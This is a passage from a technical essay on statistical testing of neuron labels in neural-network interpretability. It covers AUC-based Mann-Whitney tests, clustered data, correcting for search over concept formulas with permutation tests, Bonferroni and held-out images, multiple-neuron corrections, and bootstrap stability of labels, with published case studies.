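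Grendár concludes that the test's real null hypothesis is an AUC of 0.5, not equal distributions, as textbooks say. If he is right, the usual p-values need adjusting. The AUCs in his simulation had a standard deviation of 0.0155, whereas $\sigma_0$ is 0.0129, so a test at the 0.05 level would be significant about 10% of the time. This rate can be higher when positives are rare. It would be about 26% with 50 positives whose activations are far more spread out than those of the negatives.

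The ordinary p-value is valid for testing the null hypothesis that the neuron and the concept are unrelated, because under that hypothesis the neuron's activations have the same distribution on inputs with and without the concept. A small p-value only rules out that hypothesis. To conclude that the true AUC is above 0.5, it is better to use a confidence interval based on the spread of both groups, such as Hanley and McNeil's.

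### Pixels, tokens and near-duplicates

The test also assumes that the examples are independent, and this assumption fails more often than the others in neuron labelling. Suppose a neuron has an AUC of 0.56 for a class with 50 images, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.14. Duplicating the dataset until each image appears ten times adds no information and leaves the AUC unchanged, but the formula now counts 500 positives and the p-value drops to about 0.000003.

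Neighbouring pixels, tokens from one document and near-identical photographs are partial copies of this kind. *Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) measured the effect of such copies by simulating 50 to 200 independent clusters, each with 100 to 300 related examples, and calculating 95% confidence intervals for scores such as recall and F1. When all the examples in a cluster were strongly correlated, intervals that ignored the clusters often contained the true value only 20 to 40% of the time. Intervals that treated each cluster as a unit contained it close to 95% of the time. In one case with 50 clusters, recall varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, while the ordinary formula gave 0.6. The study didn't include AUC, but the cause of the error is the same for AUC.

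The simplest remedy is to reduce each image or document to one number before testing. *VFUSE*, the study of sparse autoencoder features in protein models, did this by averaging each feature over all positions in a protein. But proteins that share an evolutionary origin are still similar. When the researchers trained classifiers on the activations of an early layer, the AUC on test proteins was 0.72 with a random split and 0.59 when they kept related proteins on the same side of the split. They did not describe grouping related proteins for the Mann-Whitney tests on individual features, so those p-values may be too small.

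If the individual positions matter, a *permutation test* can shuffle whole images instead of pixels:

1. Compute the score on the real data.
2. Keep each image's activation map and each concept mask intact, but randomly reassign the masks to different images.
3. Recompute the score, and repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as high as the real data, the one-sided p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

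With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. Shuffling preserves the patchiness of both the activations and the masks. It also preserves any tendency they share towards one part of the picture, so a neuron that is active at the top of every photograph won't pass as a sky detector for that reason alone. The same procedure gives IoU a null distribution, which it otherwise lacks.

Documents differ in length, so researchers can't simply swap token labels between them. If the concept applies to whole documents, such as "written in French", they can shuffle the document labels and leave the tokens in place. Another option is an adjusted U test. *Use of the Mann-Whitney U-test for clustered data* (1999) describes one that still compares all pairs but uses a standard deviation that accounts for clustering.

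It isn't always obvious what the independent unit is. Hong and colleagues define clusters at the highest level at which the data are independent, which for an ImageNet hypernym may be the class rather than the photograph. For example, a neuron might respond strongly to 50 unrelated classes out of 1,000, including two of the ten classes under a hypernym. The AUC for the hypernym would be about 0.58, which is nearly six standard deviations above chance if the hypernym's 500 photographs are counted as independent. But about 9% of random sets of ten classes would include at least two of the neuron's 50, so shuffling whole classes gives a p-value of about 0.09. The photographs are good evidence that the neuron responds to those two classes, but little evidence that it responds to the category.

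## Testing a label that was chosen by search

An ordinary Mann-Whitney p-value is valid only for a concept chosen in advance. After a search, the p-value should be the probability that chance would produce an AUC this high for at least one of the labels the search could have returned. That probability can be billions of times larger than the ordinary p-value.

Statisticians call it *double dipping* when researchers use the same data to choose a question and to answer it. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a researcher who picks the candidate with the highest measured value and reports an ordinary 90% confidence interval for it. Fewer than 1% of these intervals contained the true value when there were no real differences between the candidates, compared with 78% when the differences were medium and 89% when they were strong. Double dipping therefore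 makes the intervals much less reliable when the evidence is weak, but has little effect when one candidate is far ahead of the rest.

### The best label for a neuron of pure noise

Suppose a neuron's activations are random numbers that have nothing to do with the images. The probing dataset is the ImageNet validation set, with 50,000 images in 1,000 separate classes of 50. The AUC of each class then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.041. The highest of 1,000 such values lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean:

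$$0.5 + 3.24 \times 0.041 \approx 0.63$$

The naive two-sided p-value for this class is about 0.001, which looks like good evidence. But the probability that at least one of the 1,000 classes reaches such a high AUC by chance is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0006)^{1000} \approx 0.45$$

where 0.0006 is the one-sided p-value. Nearly half of all noise neurons would have a label at least this good.

Longer formulas make the problem worse. If the researcher joins the best classes with OR, the AUC of the formula is close to the average of their separate AUCs. That average falls slowly as more classes are added. The standard deviation of the AUC under the null hypothesis falls much faster, because the label covers more images. The table shows the expected results for the same noise neuron.

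| Classes joined by OR | Images covered | AUC | Standard deviations above 0.5 | Naive p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.63 | 4.4 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 2 in 10 million |
| 5 | 250 | 0.62 | 6.4 | 2 in 10 billion |
| 10 | 500 | 0.61 | 8.4 | 6 in 10¹⁷ |

The longest of these labels has the lowest naive p-value, although all of them describe noise. Setting a minimum concept fraction can push a search towards such formulas. At 0.5%, one of the settings that Bykov and colleagues used, a label has to cover at least 250 images, which is five classes. INVERT applies the minimum at every round, so it would start from a broader WordNet category and probably reach a different formula, but it would still pick the label that happened to score best among a very large number.

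### Near-perfect scores from one or two images

Without a minimum concept fraction, a search can find much higher AUCs in noise. If a formula is true of only one image, its AUC is the share of the other images that rank below that image. For a noise neuron, this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so the best of 1,000 such formulas, each true of a different image, has an expected AUC of about 0.999. The best of 10,000 formulas that are each true of two images would typically reach 0.993, compared with about 0.92 for formulas that are each true of five.

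INVERT's length-2 formulas on ADE20K may get their near-perfect AUCs this way, and the published averages fit that explanation. With single concepts, the four layers that Bykov and colleagues examined had average AUCs from 0.88 to 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 across neurons. With two concepts, all four averages rose to between 0.995 and 0.998, and the standard deviation fell below 0.01. Every neuron should get nearly the same score if the formulas pick out one or two top images, but if they described what the neurons respond to, some neurons and layers should be harder to describe than others.

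This is only an inference, because the paper gives neither the concept fractions of these formulas nor the scores of a noise neuron. Running the same search on shuffled activations would show whether the inference is right. If the shuffled neurons also average 0.997, the real neurons' scores are no evidence that the labels fit.

### How INVERT's labels compare with noise

INVERT tests labels at the 0.05 level and doesn't correct for the search. For a neuron of pure noise, a search over 1,000 classes would almost always return a label that passes this test. A significant result is therefore very weak evidence that a label chosen by INVERT fits the neuron better than chance.

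The AUCs are often much better evidence. Only about one noise neuron in 2,000 would have an AUC above 0.70 for the best of 1,000 classes. A single-class label with an AUC of 0.90 is almost ten standard deviations above 0.5, "Chinese text", with 0.99, is about twelve above, and the three formulas for neuron 88 are 19 to 31 above. No plausible correction would make these results look like chance. The doubtful cases are labels with AUCs of roughly 0.55 to 0.70 and formulas that cover only a few images.

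### Bonferroni: counting every possible label

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which multiplies the naive p-value by the number of labels $m$ that the search could have returned:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \min(1,\; m \times p)$$

This keeps the *family-wise error rate*, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests, at or below the chosen level. It doesn't require the tests to be independent.

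The count has to include every formula the search could have returned. With 1,473 concepts, there are about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ formulas of length 5. Multiplying the noise neuron's p-value of 2 in 10 billion by this number gives far more than 1, so the corrected p-value is 1 and the false finding is no longer significant. Counting only the 8 trillion ways to choose five classes out of 1,000 would also give a corrected p-value of 1.

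The correction should count the formulas that the search skipped as well as those it scored, because the search used the activations to decide which formulas to score and mostly skipped ones that were likely to do badly. A beam search with a beam size of 3 scores about 74,000 formulas on its way to length 5. Multiplying the p-value by 74,000 gives a corrected value of about 0.00001, which still looks convincing but is too low because it leaves out the skipped formulas.

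Strong labels easily remain significant after a correction for 3.6 × 10¹⁸ formulas, because the required AUC grows slowly with the number of formulas. A label that covers 250 images needs an AUC of about 0.67, and one that covers 50 images needs about 0.88.

The weak point is the naive p-value, which has to be below about 10⁻²⁰. The normal approximation is unreliable that far from the average, especially for sparse features, where it exaggerated the evidence by a factor of nearly a million in the earlier example. Shuffling the labels of a single concept can't replace the approximation, because estimating a p-value of 10⁻²⁰ would take more than 10²⁰ shuffles.

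### Rerunning the search on shuffled data

A *maximum-statistic permutation test* avoids both the counting and the tiny p-values. It measures directly how well the search does when there is nothing to find:

1. Run the whole search on the real data and record the winner's score.
2. Shuffle the neuron's activations among the images. Leave the concept labels alone, so that concepts that overlap still overlap.
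3. Run the whole search again with the same settings, including the beam size, formula length and concept fractions, and record the new winner's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then calculate the p-value as in the earlier permutation test, by counting the shuffled searches that do at least as well as the real one.

The test compares the best label's score on the real data with the best score from each shuffle, not with the typical score of one fixed concept. For the noise neuron, a five-class label with an AUC of 0.62 would be about average among the shuffled results, so its p-value would be around 0.5.

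The permutation test is usually more powerful than a Bonferroni correction because it accounts for overlap between labels. "Dog" and "dog OR wolf" are nearly the same label, but Bonferroni counts them as two separate chances of a lucky match. The advantage is small when the concepts don't overlap. For a search that joins exactly five of the 1,000 classes, the 5% cut-off is an AUC of about 0.63 with the permutation test and 0.64 with Bonferroni over the possible choices.

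In step 1, it is better to compare how many standard deviations each winner's AUC lies above 0.5 than to compare the AUCs themselves, because this puts common and rare concepts on the same scale. The AUCs of rare concepts vary most by chance, so the highest AUC in a shuffle usually belongs to a rare concept. Suppose a neuron has an AUC of 0.60 for all 5,900 dog images. This is 25 standard deviations above 0.5, yet the label "dog" would fail a comparison of AUCs, because the best 50-image class reaches 0.63 in a typical shuffle. In an unrestricted search over overlapping concepts, the shuffled AUCs could all be close to 1, and no label could pass such a comparison.

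The main drawback of this test is its computing time. An INVERT search with a beam size of 3 and a length of 3 scores 38,298 formulas, so 999 shuffles require about 38 million scores for one neuron. However, AUC depends only on ranks, and shuffling any neuron without tied activations gives a random ordering of the images. The same 999 shuffled searches therefore work for every such neuron tested on the same images with the same settings. At a thousandth of a second per score, they take about 11 hours in total. Neurons with many zeros need their own shuffles, because the number of ties affects the result.

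### Testing on held-out images

If the researcher has split the images as described earlier, the ordinary p-value is valid on the held-out part because the label was chosen without using those images. Even if the noise neuron's best label has an AUC of 0.62 on the first part, its expected AUC on the held-out part is 0.5.

The method works however the researcher chose the label, even if the choice involved decisions that no formula could describe, such as looking at the top images and adding a concept that seemed to be missing. But if a label fails and the researcher changes the settings and tests a new label on the same held-out images, the selection problem returns.

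The table compares the AUC a five-class label needs to be significant in a one-sided test at the 0.05 level, assuming the held-out method tests on half of the images.

| Method | AUC needed |
|---|---|
| Naive test, not valid after a search | 0.53 |
| Held-out half | 0.54 |
| Permutation test for a search over five-class labels | 0.63 |
| Bonferroni over all choices of five classes | 0.64 |
| Bonferroni over all formulas of length 5 | 0.67 |

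A label can pass the held-out test with a lower AUC than the other valid methods require, but splitting the images leaves less data for the search. With only 25 images per class, the best of 1,000 noise classes has an average AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 when the search uses all the images. If a neuron's true AUC for its class is 0.65, the search would pick that class about two times in three using all the images, but little more than one time in four using half. Splitting therefore suits strong labels, while the permutation test makes better use of the data for weak ones.

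*Data carving* chooses the label on one part of the data and tests it on all the data, adjusting for the part used twice. Sood (2024), in *Selective inference is easier with p-values*, applied it to 92 psychology studies and their replications, allowing for the possibility that journals had published the originals because their results were significant. Combining each pair gave 47 significant findings, compared with 34 from the replications alone. But Neufeld and colleagues note that data carving can be hard to compute and has little ready-made software, so most researchers will find a plain split easier.

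Held-out images also help check each part of a formula. Suppose a neuron responds to beagles with an AUC of 0.95, and a researcher joins "beagle" to the four classes that happen to score highest by chance. The five-class label has an AUC of about 0.69, ten standard deviations above 0.5, so it passes even the Bonferroni correction for 3.6 × 10¹⁸ formulas. It passes correctly, because the neuron is related to the label, but four of the five classes are noise. On held-out images, "beagle" would again score about 0.95, while the other classes would each average 0.5. A researcher who reports a formula should therefore also report the held-out AUC of each part.

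### Adjusting for how the winner was chosen

*Selective inference* keeps all the data for both steps and changes the test to allow for the selection. Sood gives a simple version for choosing the best of several independent tests. If $p_{(1)}$ is the smallest p-value and $p_{(2)}$ the second smallest, the winner is significant at level $\alpha$ only if

$$p_{(1)} \le \alpha \, p_{(2)}$$

If the winner is unrelated to the neuron, its p-value was equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Given that it came first, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and the runner-up's p-value. Dividing the winner's p-value by the runner-up's therefore gives a valid p-value for the winner. In a typical case, the noise neuron's two best classes have one-sided p-values of about 0.0006 and 0.0016, so the corrected p-value is 0.37.

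The drawback is that a good label can fail because another label is almost as good. If a neuron has an AUC of 0.90 for one dog breed and 0.895 for another, both labels are highly significant on their own, but the ratio of their p-values is about 0.3, so the first label fails. Near-ties are common in labelling because many classes resemble each other. Sood shows that the rule does no better than correcting for all the tests unless some of the other p-values tend to be higher than they would be by chance.

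The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, which is nearly true for ImageNet's separate classes but not for formulas that share concepts. Neufeld and colleagues explain that each new kind of selection usually needs its own mathematical derivation, and a beam search over formulas would be a complicated case. They also cite a proof that confidence intervals from the full method are infinitely wide on average, because of cases in which the winner's margin was very small.

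To argue for selective inference, they simulated one candidate with a true value of 4 among others with a true value of 0, added noise with a standard deviation of 1, and calculated 90% intervals with a Bonferroni correction. The winner's interval contained its true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. The Bonferroni guarantee holds on average over all outcomes, but it can fail when the search picks the wrong label. A held-out test is valid whichever label the search picks, which is the stronger guarantee that selective inference is designed to give. This is a good reason to prefer a held-out test when there are enough images.

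### Many neurons at once

These methods give a valid p-value for one neuron. A layer may have hundreds of neurons, each with its own label, and each additional test is another opportunity for a false positive. If all 512 neurons in a layer were noise, about 26 labels would still pass a valid test at the 0.05 level.

*Holm's procedure* controls the family-wise error rate across neurons and finds at least as many significant results as Bonferroni. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. All the p-values before that one are significant.

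Controlling the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, is less strict. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values in the same way and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

The procedure then declares the first $k$ results significant. If 200 of 512 neurons pass, it accepts p-values up to about 0.02, whereas Bonferroni would require 0.0001, but about 10 of the 200 labels might be false. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence. Neurons in one layer respond to the same images, so their tests are not independent, and a careful study would check the result by shuffling.

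This is reasonable for a survey of a layer, where a few wrong labels do little harm. Holm's correction is better when each label will support a separate conclusion, such as a decision to remove a neuron.

Both procedures need p-values that already account for the search over concepts. If a researcher labelled each of 512 noise neurons with the best of 1,000 classes and applied Benjamini-Hochberg to the naive p-values, practically all 512 labels would pass. Nearly every winning label has a naive p-value below 0.05, so correcting for the number of neurons does not filter them out.

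### Labels confirmed on new images

A group centred on Kansas State University labels neurons using *Concept Induction*, which finds a logical description that separates positive from negative examples, and tests the labels on held-out data. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a layer of 64 neurons in a scene classifier. For each neuron, the positive examples were images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples were images that activated it to at most 20%. The software searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for the description that best separated the two sets.

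The researchers then entered each label into Google Images and collected up to 200 new pictures. They used 80% of these for a first check, and a label passed if at least 80% of those pictures activated the neuron. They kept the other 20% for a Mann-Whitney test, which compared the neuron's activations on pictures for its own label with its activations on pictures for the other labels.

The search chose "crosswalk" for neuron 1. In the first check, 165 of 186 pictures (89%) activated the neuron. Of the 47 reserved pictures, 43 activated it. The average activation was 4.17 on those 47 and 0.67 on the pictures for other labels, and the p-value was below 0.00001.

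Twenty neurons passed the first check, and 19 of these were significant at the 0.05 level. Because the test pictures were new, the researchers need to correct only for the 20 tests they made, not for two million categories. They describe no such correction, but their published p-values are enough to make one. Seventeen are below 0.00001, and the others are 0.0049, 0.0209 and 0.0995. The Bonferroni correction, with a threshold of 0.0025, leaves 17 significant. The Holm correction, which compares the last three with 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, leaves 19. The z-scores show that the p-values are one-sided. With two-sided p-values, the Holm correction would leave 18.

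The label that failed the second test was "building", for neuron 0. It had passed the first check because 89% of the pictures for "building" activated the neuron, but the neuron is active on most pictures anyway, including 72% of those for other labels.

The definition of "activate" is unclear. The 2023 paper counts a picture only if it reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, which is 8.72 for neuron 1. But the reserved pictures averaged 4.17, which is too low for 91% of them to have reached 8.72. The 2024 version says only that the neuron "activates", which probably means any activation above zero. If so, the first check is much easier to pass than the original wording implies. The Mann-Whitney test is unaffected because it uses the activations themselves.

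Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) put labels from two other sources through the same two stages in that later version, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. CLIP-Dissect's labels passed the first check for 8 neurons and the test for all 8. Labels written by the language model GPT-4 passed the first check for 27 neurons and the test for 25. Most labels that passed the first check were significant whatever their source. The sources differed more in how many of the 64 neurons had labels that passed the first check.

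*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and dataset. Of the 32 neurons that passed the first check, 29 were significant. Applied to the published p-values, Bonferroni would keep 26 of these, Holm 28 and Benjamini-Hochberg all 29. The choice of correction matters little here because most of the p-values are tiny, even though each test had only about 20 pictures for the neuron's own label.

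In August, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) reran the whole pipeline on the same dataset with a retrained network in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* This time 25 neurons passed the first check and 24 were significant. They attribute the differences to the retraining. The test applies to one trained network, and retraining can produce different neurons.

Pictures from a web search are a demanding test because a label has to work on images from a new source. However, they are not fully independent, since results for one search term often include near-copies and a random split puts some of these in both parts. The p-values may therefore be too small. They also come from comparisons with a few dozen other search terms, so a significant result only means that the neuron responds more to pictures for its own term than to pictures for those. Among the 29 significant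 labels in the case study, "fence" had a p-value of 0.0006, but 79% of the pictures for other labels also activated its neuron.

### Searching for "grandmother cells" in TabPFN

A *grandmother cell* is a neuron that responds to only one concept. In January 2026, Knauer and Rodner looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Their study, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, used hospital emergency records and treated diagnosis codes as the concepts. They searched every pairing of a neuron with a concept for the pair with the best balance of two scores.

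Both scores use *mutual information*, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether a patient has a diagnosis. A neuron's *surprisal* for a diagnosis is $-\log \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the share of all neurons that have at least as much mutual information with that diagnosis. The neuron with the most mutual information therefore has the highest surprisal. A neuron's *selectivity* for a diagnosis is its surprisal for that diagnosis divided by the sum of its surprisals for all diagnoses, so selectivity equals 1 if the neuron's surprisal for every other diagnosis is 0.

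The null hypothesis is that no neuron has a special association with any concept, and no concept with any neuron. If the scores are also independent, the p-value for a selectivity $s$ with $C$ concepts is $(1-s)^{C-1}$, and the p-value for surprisal is $\hat p$ itself. With $N$ neurons, the corrected p-value is

$$p = \min\big(1,\; 2NC \times \min(\hat p,\; (1-s)^{C-1})\big)$$

This is a Bonferroni correction for the whole search. There are $NC$ pairs to choose from, and the factor of 2 accounts for taking the better of two scores. TabPFN has 2,304 neurons across 12 layers, so with the 24 broadest diagnosis groups the full correction factor is $2 \times 2{,}304 \times 24 = 110{,}592$.

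The best pair was significant in two of four prediction tasks. For predicting transfer to intensive care, a neuron matched congenital conditions with a selectivity of 0.73 and a corrected p-value of 0.000002. For predicting hospital admission, another matched transport accidents with a selectivity of 0.62 and a p-value of 0.006. In the other two tasks, the selectivities were 0.53 and 0.30, with p-values of 0.89 and 1.

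Surprisal can't produce a significant result in this test. Even the top neuron has a $\hat p$ of $1/N$, and multiplying that by $2NC$ gives $2C$, which is more than 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the outcome. In one of the tasks without a significant result, the neuron had the highest possible surprisal but a p-value of 1.

The paper also notes that its calculation assumes independent scores, ignoring connections between layers and relationships between diagnoses, and may be inaccurate when data are scarce. The Bonferroni correction adjusts for the number of tests but doesn't fix an inaccurate p-value. Shuffling the diagnoses among patients and repeating the search would need fewer assumptions. The highest selectivity was 0.73, so neither significant neuron was a true grandmother cell.

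### 24,576 features and one word

The same problem arises when the concept is fixed and researchers search for the feature that matches it best. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features related to mistakes by GPT-2 small, an early language model. They gave it 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The model got 239 right. They compared the activations of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features on the failed and successful prompts.

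At the 0.05 level, about 1,200 of these features should be significant by chance. The researchers used Holm's procedure, which starts by requiring a p-value of about 0.000002, and 146 features passed. They chose it over false discovery rate control because they planned to read each significant feature's description by hand, and a false positive would have wasted that work or suggested a false explanation.

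The feature with the largest difference had an automatically generated description about cryptographic keys. It was almost inactive except on the 45 prompts in which one person gives another "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of these and on only 19 of the other 255. When the researchers removed the "keys" prompts and repeated the analysis, the number of significant features fell from 146 to 5, though having fewer failures also made differences harder to detect.

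The correction worked, since the differences were not chance findings. But most of the 146 features seem to have reflected one word, so they were not 146 separate discoveries. The prompts used only eight objects, so a test of whether a feature predicts failure in general has closer to eight independent examples than 300. It is not surprising to find a feature that responds to the object with the most failures.

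The correction also did not guarantee that the top feature was the best match. That feature differed between failed and successful prompts by 2.93 standard deviations, and the next two differed by 2.90 and 2.89. The researchers then generated prompts with five random seeds, including the original. The model failed on 75 to 93% of the "keys" prompts in every run, but the original top feature ranked first in only one.

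## How much the score and the label would change with new data

A valid p-value is evidence only about whether chance could have produced a label's score. It doesn't show how much of a winning AUC of 0.90 is due to luck, or whether another sample of similar images would have given the neuron a different label.

The winning score is too high on average, because candidates whose scores are high by chance on these images are more likely to win. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) points out that the bias is largest when many candidates have similar scores. If ten ImageNet classes all had a true AUC of 0.80 for a neuron, the best of them would score about 0.86 on average. If one class had a true AUC of 0.95 and the rest were near 0.5, the winner's score would hardly be inflated.

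### A bound that covers every concept at once

Yan and colleagues limit this error for a whole list of concepts. Let $\mathrm{sim}(f,c;D_{\text{probe}})$ be the score on the probing dataset and $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$ the true score over all the inputs that the dataset represents. If the list $C$ is finite and the images are independent random draws, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept on the list satisfies

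$$\left|\mathrm{sim}(f,c;D_{\text{probe}}) - \mathrm{sim}(f,c)\right| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right)$$

The error for one fixed concept exceeds the margin $r(\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. Dividing $\delta$ by the number of concepts relies on the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the error for each of 1,473 concepts has at most a 0.05/1,473 chance of exceeding its margin, the chance that any of them does is at most 0.05. The Bonferroni correction uses the same reasoning. Because the bound covers every concept, it also covers whichever one the search selects.

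For AUC, the margin for one concept is

$$r(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of images and $\rho$ is the concept fraction. The formula comes from Agarwal, Graepel and colleagues (2004), in *A Large Deviation Bound for the Area Under the ROC Curve*. They started from how far a single image can move the AUC. Replacing one of the $N_1$ images with the concept changes it by at most $1/N_1$, and replacing one of the $N_0$ others changes it by at most $1/N_0$. A general inequality then limits the combined effect of all the images. When a concept is rare, each of its few images can move the AUC a long way, so the margin is wide.

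Yan and colleagues state the theorem with a single margin, but for AUC each concept has its own margin because $\rho$ differs between concepts. The table gives the margins for 50,000 images at 95% confidence.

| Images with the concept | One label fixed in advance | 1,473 concepts | About 10¹¹ formulas of length 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 5,900 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

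The size of the list matters less than the concept fraction because the margin depends on list size only through a logarithm. Going from 1,473 concepts to 100 billion formulas raises the margin for a label with 500 images from 0.11 to 0.17. But a search over formulas can return labels that are true of only two images. The margin for those labels is above 1, so the bound gives no information about their near-perfect AUCs.

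The bound also limits how far the chosen label's true AUC can fall below that of the best label on the list. The gap is at most the sum of the two labels' margins, which is about 0.21 if both labels cover 500 images. If both cover only 50, the limit is 0.66, which is too large to be useful.

These margins are conservative. The formula has to hold for any distribution of activations, including one in which each image with the concept outranks either all the other images or none of them. For a noise neuron and classes of 50 images, the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.17 for the whole list, about half the guaranteed 0.33. The formula also gives the same margin whatever the AUC, although a very high AUC varies less from sample to sample. Yan and colleagues add that they don't use the relationships between concepts, so overlapping labels count as separate chances of error.

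A held-out test usually estimates the true AUC much more precisely than the bound does. If a single-class label has an AUC of 0.90 on all 50,000 images, the bound guarantees only that its true AUC is above 0.57. If the label is instead chosen on half of the images and scores 0.90 on the other half, where the class has 25 images, an ordinary 95% interval is roughly 0.82 to 0.98. This interval doesn't need correcting for the search over labels, because the label was chosen on different images.

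### Which scores settle down fastest

The margins for the other scores have the same form,

$$r(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is an effective number of images. The table below applies it to a list of 1,473 concepts, with 50,000 images, a neuron that counts as active on 2,500 of them and a concept that is true of 50.

| Score | Effective number of images, $m$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
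| Accuracy | All images | 0.01 |
| Precision | Images on which the neuron is active | 0.05 |
| IoU | Images with the concept, activity or both | 0.05 |
| Recall | Images with the concept | 0.33 |
| AUC | $\rho(1-\rho)n$, here about 50 | 0.33 |

Yan and colleagues checked the pattern on 1,000 simulated datasets per setting, with a neuron active on 5% of images. For each score, they recorded the error bound that held 95% of the time. When the concept was also true of 5% of images, accuracy converged fastest and AUC second fastest, ahead of IoU, precision and recall. When the concept was true of 0.1% of images, AUC and recall had much larger errors than precision and IoU.

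Another simulation used 1,000 concepts with fractions from 0.01% to 10%. It selected the concept with the highest measured score and compared that concept's true score with the highest true score on the list. The gap shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many images. As the number of images grew, AUC did considerably better on real ImageNet images than in the simulations. The ImageNet tests used the output neurons of a ResNet-50, which separate their own classes very well, but hidden neurons rarely separate concepts that well.

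Yan and colleagues suggest switching to another score when concepts are rare. This advice needs caution because the errors are in absolute units and the scores have different ranges. In the simulation with the rare concept, the true recall was 0.90 and the true precision only 0.018. With 50,000 images, random variation would be about 0.04 for recall and 0.003 for precision, or 5% and 15% of the true values. IoU has the same problem. A neuron active on 2,500 images can't have an IoU above 0.02 with a concept true of 50, so a margin of 0.05 is larger than any score the concept could get. Accuracy stabilises quickly partly because rare concepts hardly affect it, which is also why it did badly at detecting spoiled labels.

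### Relabelling the neuron on resampled images

To find out whether the label itself would change, Yan and colleagues use the *bootstrap*, which imitates new datasets by resampling the one at hand:

1. Draw $n$ images at random from the $n$ images in the probing dataset, with replacement. Some images appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Run the whole labelling method on the resample and record the winning label as one vote.
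3. Repeat this $K$ times and calculate each label's share of the votes.
4. Starting with the label that has the most votes, add labels to a candidate set until the set holds at least $t$ votes.

The researchers used 100 resamples and a threshold of 95 votes. They only had to compute the network's activations once, because these don't change between resamples. For CLIP-Dissect, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time. A search over formulas takes longer, about an hour per neuron with the INVERT settings and speed assumed earlier.

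Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 but less stable on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. The table gives averages over neurons.

| Network | Votes for the top label, Network Dissection | Votes for the top label, CLIP-Dissect | Labels needed for 90% of votes, Network Dissection | Labels needed for 90% of votes, CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.2% | 66.9% | 2.08 | 3.11 |
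| ViT-B/16 | 91.3% | 51.2% | 1.34 | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 27.8% | 53.7% | 6.99 | 5.61 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the locations of objects. That can't be the whole explanation, since the method uses locations on ConvNeXt too.

Near-synonyms can split the vote, so a label's vote share can be low even when the neuron's meaning is clear. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect with between 100 and 50,000 images, the labels for one neuron were "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and those for another included both "python" and "reptiles". Someone has to read the candidate set to see whether its labels describe one thing or several.

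Resampling exposes some labels that scored well by chance. For a noise neuron, the best of 1,000 classes would score highest in only about one resample in eight, because many other classes score nearly as well. A formula that is true of only one image can't score highest in more than about 63% of resamples, because the rest don't include that image.

### Why resamples are not new datasets

A high vote share is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance errors in the original sample carry over into every resample. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) proved that the ordinary bootstrap can misjudge how uncertain a ranking is when candidates are tied or nearly tied.

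Suppose two labels are equally good and no other comes close. Across new datasets, each would win half the time. But in the researcher's one dataset, one label is ahead by chance, and the resamples vary around that lead instead of around zero. If the lead is large compared with the random variation, the same label wins in nearly all the resamples. In about one dataset out of ten, one of the two labels would win in at least 95% of the resamples.

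Hall and Miller show that smaller resamples can correct this, but the researcher has to choose the size. Rare concepts limit how small a resample can be, because 5,000 images would include only about five from each ImageNet class. A simpler check is to split the images into two halves and label the neuron separately on each. The halves share no images, so chance patterns in one don't affect the label from the other, although each half gives a less stable label than the full dataset would.

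### Checking the coverage theorem

Yan and colleagues also offer a theorem on the probability that the candidate set $S$ contains the right label $c^*$, meaning the one with the highest true score. They assume that $c^*$ is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other by at least a margin $\Delta$. They then define $p$, an upper limit on the probability that one trial picks the wrong label, by

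$$r\!\left(\frac{p}{|C|}\right) = \frac{\Delta}{2}$$

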